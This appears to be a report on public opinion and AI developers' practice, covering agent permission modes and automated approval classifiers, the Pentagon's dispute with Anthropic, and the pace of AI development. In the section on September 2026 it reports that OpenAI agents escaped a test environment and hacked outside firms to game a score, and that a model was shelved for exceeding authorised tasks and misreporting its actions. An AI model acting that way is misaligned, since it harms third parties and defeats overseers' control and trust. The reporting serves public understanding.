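Chatbots answer questions and leave users to act on the answers, but developers now also sell AI agents that take actions themselves, and employers, lenders and armies use AI for their own purposes. Surveys and public debates often treat all these uses as one issue, "human control", although the people at risk differ. A programmer who lets an agent edit files chose the agent and can stop it, unlike a job applicant rejected by software or a civilian near a weapon that picks its own targets.

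### Decisions about people

In their July 2026 survey, the Rutgers researchers also asked about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than 10% of respondents would let AI make the final decision in any of these without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involvement.

Another 34% of respondents for hiring and 26% for parole would let AI assist a person who makes the decision. For hiring, at least 79% therefore oppose letting AI make the final decision and fewer than 10% would allow it, a margin of at least 69 points. The margin on whether AI should take part in hiring at all is much smaller, between 1 and 20 points. The survey's non-random sample could hardly account for a 69-point margin by itself.

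An employer could therefore meet most of the objections by having a person make the final decision. In practice, this would change little if the recruiter accepted every ranking the software produced.

The survey has other limits. The researchers did not tell respondents how AI compares with the people who make these decisions now, and someone who imagines a careful parole board may answer differently from someone who imagines an overworked one. Lenders have also used automated credit scores for decades, so some of the people who want no AI in lending have probably received loans based on them. The researchers also did not measure how often employers or lenders already let AI decide alone, so the survey shows a strong preference but not how far practice departs from it. Where practice does depart from it, the employer or lender is usually responsible, and the frontier developer is only a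 supplier.

AP-NORC's September poll asked a broader, less specific question, and about eight in ten adults called human control of AI an extremely or very important priority for the government. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave this answer in similar shares, although they disagreed about the pace of AI. They may have agreed partly because the phrase is so broad. Different respondents may have been thinking of parole decisions, armed drones or a superintelligent machine that nobody can switch off. Wanting the government to act also doesn't mean trusting it to do so, and 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

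### What agents do without asking

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The user sets a task and the model chooses an action, known as a *tool call*. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. This cycle sometimes repeats hundreds of times. The developer decides which tool calls need approval and whether a person or another program gives it.

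AI products differ a good deal in how much control they give users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, found five that users could not easily steer or interrupt after sending a request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests of five Anthropic and OpenAI products in May and June 2026. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the user for permission by default, but with exceptions that were hard to see. Under the setting "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking because an automated reviewer had already approved it. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions. ChatGPT also appeared to use automated checks, but these made it stricter.

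The best data on what users choose come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time of the February study, it asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

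That is plausible, but the rise to 40% may be due as much to distrustful users leaving as to what the others learned. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. Those who distrusted the agent had presumably stopped using it long before then. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that even the experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

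*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, contradicts Anthropic's reassuring finding that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In the study, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent or objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts. People seem to supervise their agents mostly after the agents have finished. This is often good enough for code, which a programmer can restore to an earlier version, but not for an email already sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from its business customers and other outside developers were irreversible.

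### Automated approval becomes the default

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its main individual plans and its Team plan began in "auto mode" from 14 August, unless the user had already set a different default. In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and Claude then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default the following week. Large business customers at first had to switch auto mode on themselves. Users can still choose a manual mode, according to Anthropic's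 documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

Anthropic's main argument is that manual approval had become a formality, since users approved 97% of permission prompts. To test whether people would notice a bad one, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

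The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial environment, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without a pause. Even so, a difference of 75 points is hard to attribute to the setting, particularly as real users approve nearly everything too. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, but a safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, and the users had chosen their own mode. Cautious people may have picked manual approval for their riskiest work.

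The experiment supports the conclusion that automated review is safer than human review only for the task Anthropic tested, approving a long stream of mostly harmless commands, which people do badly. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Disagreeing with a plan is easier than spotting a bad command, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but users evidently do think about some of the questions they get. A product could combine the classifier with a few such questions at important moments. Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves is close to this.

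The 97% figure is also relevant to hiring and parole. If programmers approve an AI's commands by habit even when their own work is at stake, recruiters may well approve its recommendations about applicants the same way. A rule that "a human makes the final decision" would then satisfy the Rutgers respondents' stated preference but give applicants little protection.

### Users and everyone else

Developers can argue that people who use agents have shown they want less oversight, and there is some evidence for this. Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks entirely, and about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. These users had to choose less oversight, which is better evidence of preference than leaving a default alone. Since August, less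 oversight has been the default, so the number of people in auto mode is now no better evidence of what users want than the number who leave Anthropic's training toggle on.

But these were largely programmers deciding about their own projects. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample of outside customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A programmer who turns off approvals saves time but accepts some risk. Part of that risk falls on people who have no say in the decision, such as the customers whose records are in the database. The classifier gives outsiders some protection because it checks for actions aimed beyond the user's own systems. However, Anthropic's published tests mostly measure damage to the user. The examples on its severity scale range from an overwritten scratch file to the leak of a company's entire source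 code, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for harm to third parties.

It is unknown whether non-users object to automated approval. The Rutgers questions were about consequential decisions such as parole, and few people would consider a programmer's file edits comparable. AP-NORC's question was so general that Anthropic could claim to satisfy it, since users still set the rules and can stop the agent. To measure any gap between public opinion and company practice, pollsters would need to ask more concrete questions, such as whether an agent may write to strangers or spend its user's money without asking first. Developers cannot treat heavy use as proof that people are comfortable with AI. Rutgers found that 48% of daily AI users were worried about the technology, nearly the same share as among all adults.

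### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic defended a limit on AI weapons that most Americans support, and the government punished it for that. In 2025, the Pentagon hired Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to supply AI for military use, and Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without a human decision.

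In the last week of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to drop the exceptions. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more control over its products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on Thursday. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reports both sides' reasons. Amodei said that AI was not yet reliable enough to run deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He called the threats "inherently contradictory" because officials were treating Claude as both a security risk and essential to security. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the military had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance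 of Americans was illegal. He said the military would not let a company dictate terms for operational decisions.

Both sides disavowed the uses that worried the public, but they disagreed about who should have the power to rule them out. The Pentagon's position rests on a serious argument: voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a supplier's private rules are a poor way to settle military policy. Amodei conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and asked for an exception only in "a narrow set of cases". Anthropic's supporters see a promise to avoid these uses as a weaker safeguard than a contract that forbids them.

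After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the supply chain label. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, calls this use of the label almost unprecedented, because the government normally reserves it for opponents such as China. It also reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands.

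### What Americans thought of the dispute

Two polls measured public opinion early in the dispute. Morning Consult conducted one of them for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, surveying 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the deadline. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, though another 49% supported researching them without deploying them. Asked to choose, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

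Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters in early March, after Anthropic had sued. *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth and his department, and 21% were unsure. The wording probably helped Anthropic, because the pollster described the company's rules as a way to prevent misuse and Hegseth's view as a duty to support national defense without conditions. A more general question included a middle option. On that question, 42% said the company should decide how the military uses its AI, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% favoured the military.

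The parties agreed on the principle and split over the dispute:

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | ITIF | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| AI is not reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without oversight | ITIF | 77 | 73 | 4 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used | ITIF | 58 | 43 | 15 |
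| Sides with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research | 78 | 14 | 64 |

The last row comes from a different pollster, which surveyed voters instead of all adults, after the dispute had become more public. Those differences can hardly explain a jump to 64 points. More likely, many Republicans who want a human to control lethal force also trust a Republican administration to ensure that, and took its side once the question named Hegseth.

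In the February poll, 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or nothing about the story, and 12% had heard a lot. Many were therefore reacting to a description they had just read, so the polls are stronger evidence of views on human control of weapons than of views on Anthropic. Support for company limits also came with little trust in the companies. When ITIF asked whom respondents trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies, 14% the military and 22% an independent scientific or ethics board.

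Downloads of Claude rose during the dispute. Some of the new users presumably meant to support Anthropic, and a download is slightly better evidence of a person's preferences than a survey answer. But the app was free to download, and few adults had been using Claude, so a week of front-page coverage would have brought in curious people whatever they thought of autonomous weapons. Consumers also could not boycott the Pentagon as a customer.

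### The outcome so far

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts have disagreed. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the wider ban on Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the Pentagon's label, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but free to work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Defense contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

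The final rulings followed the same pattern. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August the California judge found the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the separate Pentagon label by two votes to one. The majority found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered part of the contract, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A developer that can change its model after selling it is able to do this, whatever its intentions.

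Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). By mid-September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the customer they were meant to bind. Its refusal did little to constrain the Pentagon, which had at least three other suppliers.

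On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would remove the label, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or stop anyone from building a weapon that fires without a human decision. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had called in February for Congress to set binding rules for the use of AI in national security.

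## How fast AI is developed and released

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies were ready to replace it. Developers say the same competition is why they build AI quickly, although most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. "Too fast" can mean at least four things, and a company that slowed one might not slow the others.

### Four kinds of speed

When people say AI is moving too fast, they may mean that it is gaining abilities too quickly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow roughly tenfold in a year. This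 doesn't mean that AI becomes ten times as useful each year, because METR mostly uses software tasks and few employers would rely on an agent that fails half the time.

Others may mean that new models come out too often. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and took another 13 months to release GPT-6. Smaller releases also became more frequent. OpenAI released two major models in 2024 (GPT-4o and a preview of o1) and at least five in 2025. Anthropic went from two (Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to at least four. These counts are rough because companies decide what deserves a new name. The counts also exclude models that a company uses but does not sell. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A company could therefore release models less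 often and still develop them just as quickly.

A third complaint is that companies leave too little time for safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that some people testing a forthcoming OpenAI model had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said it took two months to discover some dangerous abilities. Automated tests can help testers do more in a short period, but they help less with problems that nobody has thought to test for.

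Finally, AI may be spreading into daily life too quickly. The rise in chatbot use that Gottfried and colleagues recorded is one measure of this spread. Employers, schools and phone makers influence its speed as much as AI developers do. Even if every frontier developer stopped training new models, the existing ones could keep spreading for years.

### What respondents seem to mean

Pollsters don't usually specify which of these speeds respondents should judge, but other answers in the same polls offer some clues. In its poll of 9–11 May 2026 for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains for everyone, and 51% were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depend on. Three weeks later, YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built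 an artificial superintelligence, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. More people thought AI reasons worse than humans than thought it reasons better. Many of those who object to the pace are probably thinking about jobs and daily life, which a delay to the next model would affect only slowly.

The opinion margin was 42 points in both YouGov polls, although the share saying "too fast" fell from 71% in the first to 65% in the second. The answers add up to 100% in the first poll and 88% in the second, presumably because the second offered a "not sure" option. People without a firm opinion therefore seem to have divided about evenly when they had to choose. This is evidence against one possible explanation for AP-NORC's smaller margin, that such people mostly accept the pace. It doesn't rule out that explanation, because YouGov changed its wording slightly and each poll has a sampling error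 of about 3.5 points.

The party split was wider in AP-NORC's September poll than in YouGov's mid-May poll, almost entirely because a smaller share of Republicans said "too fast" (54%, compared with 68%). The Democratic figures were nearly the same, at 76% and 77%. Some Republicans may have changed their minds or followed President Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown earlier in September, but the difference could also come from the pollsters' methods. The polls also differ on age. YouGov found the most objections among people over 65, whereas Fortune reports that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll.

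In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development since 2023, commissioned a survey asking 2,000 adults about policies on the pace of AI development. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible".

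Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's own report, shows that respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, with a note that supporters expect many benefits and critics warn of "significant" or "extreme" risks. The descriptions are reasonably balanced, though the one on superhuman AI adds that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Of the respondents, 83% rated curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while no more than 64% rated any reason against developing it as good.

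Respondents rated each policy separately, which makes the large majorities less impressive. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. FLI presents the 5% figure as the level of support for the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", but 39% of daily AI users supported unrestricted development when asked about it as a policy. Bryson Gillette says it selected respondents at random, but some came from an online panel, so this may not be a probability sample. FLI's survey is good evidence that most Americans want stricter control of advanced AI, but weaker evidence that almost two-thirds would still want a pause after hearing its downsides.

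### Why a company does not slow down alone

Developers often say that a company that slows down alone would only hand the lead to others. They argue that its customers and best researchers would move to faster rivals, and that it would lose its influence over how the industry behaves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei emphasizes this influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that responsible practices spread from one company to others because recruits and customers ask for them, and that a leading company has the most power to start this. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

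They also argue that delay harms people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly increase economic growth. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does lead to earlier cures, some people will die during a slowdown who would have been saved if development had been faster.

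The last part of the argument is that Chinese developers could catch up if American companies slowed down together, and Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The American lead may be short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The leading American companies have stronger models they have not released, so their lead is probably longer than that.

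The first two arguments weaken each other when applied to a single company. If rivals would quickly fill the gap, patients would get their cures at nearly the same time, and few would die because of one company's delay. If rivals could not fill it, the delay would lead to more deaths, but it would also slow the development of the most advanced AI, which is what the objectors want. The argument about lost lives therefore applies mainly to a slowdown across the whole industry. Even then, supporters of a slowdown can reply that badly controlled AI would put some of those lives at risk.

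The argument about competition with China applies to the whole industry, but it supports more than one policy. Trump uses it to reject a slowdown, while Amodei uses it to argue for restricting exports of AI technology to China and seeking an agreement with Beijing. Amodei thinks the United States can protect its lead and still take more care.

Axios describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The table shows the simplest case, with two companies. In each cell, the first number is company A's result and the second is company B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

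| | B slows down | B keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A keeps racing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

One remedy is to make racing more expensive, for example with a government fine. If the numbers stand for amounts of money and the fine for racing is more than one point, a lone racer gets less than 3 and two racers get less than 1 each. Slowing down is then each company's best choice whatever the other does.

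A fine is unnecessary if the companies care enough about safety. Suppose each would rather have both slow down than win the race, so that the 3s become 5s. Each company's best response is then to do whatever its rival does, so it needs proof of what the rival is doing. Anthropic has said it has such preferences. According to the legal site Lawfare, the company expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

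Repeated choices can also help companies keep an agreement not to race. Suppose the companies choose again every few months, and each goes back to racing for good once it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Inspectors make cheating less attractive by catching it sooner. But the agreement may fail if AI can rapidly improve itself, because a company might hope to gain a permanent lead before anyone noticed, and so care little about later rounds.

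The real industry has more than two companies, and some are in China, where an American fine would not reach them. The table also omits everyone outside the companies who would benefit from AI or suffer from an accident. And it assumes that a company does badly if it slows down alone, an assumption companies have an interest in believing. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may be better able to slow down than the table implies.

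### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, some of the people building AI began to agree with the public about its pace. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the statement asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

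Amodei went further on 12 September and wrote that companies had to slow down now, both because AI was getting better at building its own successors and because of the Hugging Face incident, which he thought a more capable group of agents could have turned into a catastrophe. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) takes its headline from Elon Musk's reply and also quotes Altman's, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

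Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, the second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but giving them access does not itself slow the company down. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

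Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying US subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the four leaders' statements on 12 September amounted to an agreement to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, which would leave subscribers with less for their money.

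The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if companies controlled safety through private agreements, so the plaintiffs were not simply asking for faster AI. They did not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei's essay had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. The claim looks difficult to prove because it requires an agreement between the companies, and executives who publicly approve of an essay have not obviously made one.

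Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A Lawfare article had argued in March that uncertainty about antitrust law was already making AI companies wary of working together on safety. In the payoff table, the risk of a lawsuit lowers the reward for slowing down together but doesn't change the reward for racing. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem, because no company would need its rivals' agreement.

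### What the companies did next

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI releasing models at "breakneck speed": GPT-6 Astra in early September, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week of the 21st, after Altman had endorsed a slowdown. But Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped again.

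Two days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the tasks users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

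OpenAI's decision is better evidence than an essay because the company gave up a planned product while its rivals kept selling theirs. It shows that a frontier developer can hold back a model on its own, without a law or an agreement. But OpenAI probably gave up less than it seemed. It expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, and customers would not want such an agent if it exceeded its instructions and then misreported its actions. OpenAI therefore had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve the model.

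OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so customers waited only a month or two longer than planned for an improved Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That may be true, but METR's figures, published the same month, showed no sign that AI's abilities were growing more slowly.

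On 30 November Anthropic made its first promises to slow its own development. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait could get longer over time.

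If one new model arrived in each 3.6-month doubling period and all research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time to roughly 4.1 months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to roughly 5.6 to 6.6 months. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. The six-week delay is a larger concession than the 14-day wait, but Anthropic has so far promised it for only one model.

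Investors did not seem to mind the delays. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price proves little, especially when the delays were so modest, but it does not support the idea that investors punish the first company to slow down.

Critics thought the promises were too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, although the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with parts of the proposed law but objected that Anthropic was still racing to build superintelligence, which pushed its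 rivals to race too.

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed, which is fairly close to the slow, heavily regulated development that 73% of FLI's respondents supported. But 64% supported a pause until AI is proven safe, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

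## How developers consult the public and what they do with the answers

Developers know roughly what the public thinks of them, and some pay for the research. In late 2025 YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic, which published the findings in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. A company can publish such a figure and carry on as before, partly because of pressure from competitors and partly because the customers, staff and investors it depends on see AI differently from the public.

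### Customers, staff and investors

According to Anthropic, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their private lives. They were more often young, male, urban and college-educated than other people. They also worried less about every harm Anthropic listed and were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. A developer hears far more from heavy users like these than from people who avoid its product. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users in 70 languages about their hopes and fears, so it could not reach people who avoid chatbots because of what companies might do with their data.

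People who use AI heavily are no less likely to want it regulated. Among heavy users, 74% wanted the government involved in AI's development and regulation, compared with 71% of all respondents, and the two groups wanted nearly the same things in eight policy areas. Heavy users were calmer about AI's harms, but a developer can't assume that using the product is the reason. Nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, so they may have been calmer before they ever used AI.

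Experts differ from the public in a similar way. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel with those of 1,013 experts drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered the survey in the second half of 2024.

| Opinion | US adults (%) | AI experts (%) |
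|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11 | 47 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24 | 76 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66 | 70 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55 | 57 |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | about 60 | 56 |

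The experts were far more hopeful than the public, but similar shares of both groups wanted control and feared weak regulation. The public was less pessimistic about truck driving, where 33% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 62% of experts. The experts were conference speakers, and many work at universities, so they are an imperfect stand-in for a developer's staff. Of the university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

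Anthropic has since surveyed its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of employees and US adults to mostly the same questions, asked in August 2026. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment.

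The 39% is probably a little too high. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the adults came from an opt-in panel and could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The employee survey received 1,334 replies, at a company that had more than 5,000 employees by November, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to answer. Neither problem could explain most of the 52-point difference.

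These are forecasts, though, and people who expect rapid progress may still want the means to slow it, as the AI employees behind July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement did. The forecasts matter because an employee who expects major discoveries within four years will think a slowdown postpones them, while someone who does not expect them will see little to lose from a delay.

Investors want a return, and at the prices they now pay, that requires rapid growth. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the following week. It also reports doubts that Anthropic's safety culture can survive on the stock market. A spokesperson replied that the company wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Investors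 seem to tolerate some caution. They bought the shares after Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, and the price rose when the company announced its modest delays. Nobody has tested how much more caution they would accept.

### How the consultations work

Since 2023, developers have also asked members of the public how their products should behave. The table lists the main consultations and Anthropic's large survey.

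| Exercise | People consulted | Subject | Named result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Rules for a chatbot | An experimental model |
| Meta forum, October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Principles for chatbots | No product change in Meta's overview |
| Meta forum, October 2024 | 887 people in five countries | How agents treat users | No product change in Meta's overview |
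| OpenAI survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which replies are best | Some changes to OpenAI's rulebook |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Uses of AI agents | No product change in Meta's overview |
| Anthropic Public Record, published 2026 | 51,993 Americans | Hopes, fears and regulation | No change to Anthropic's own practice |

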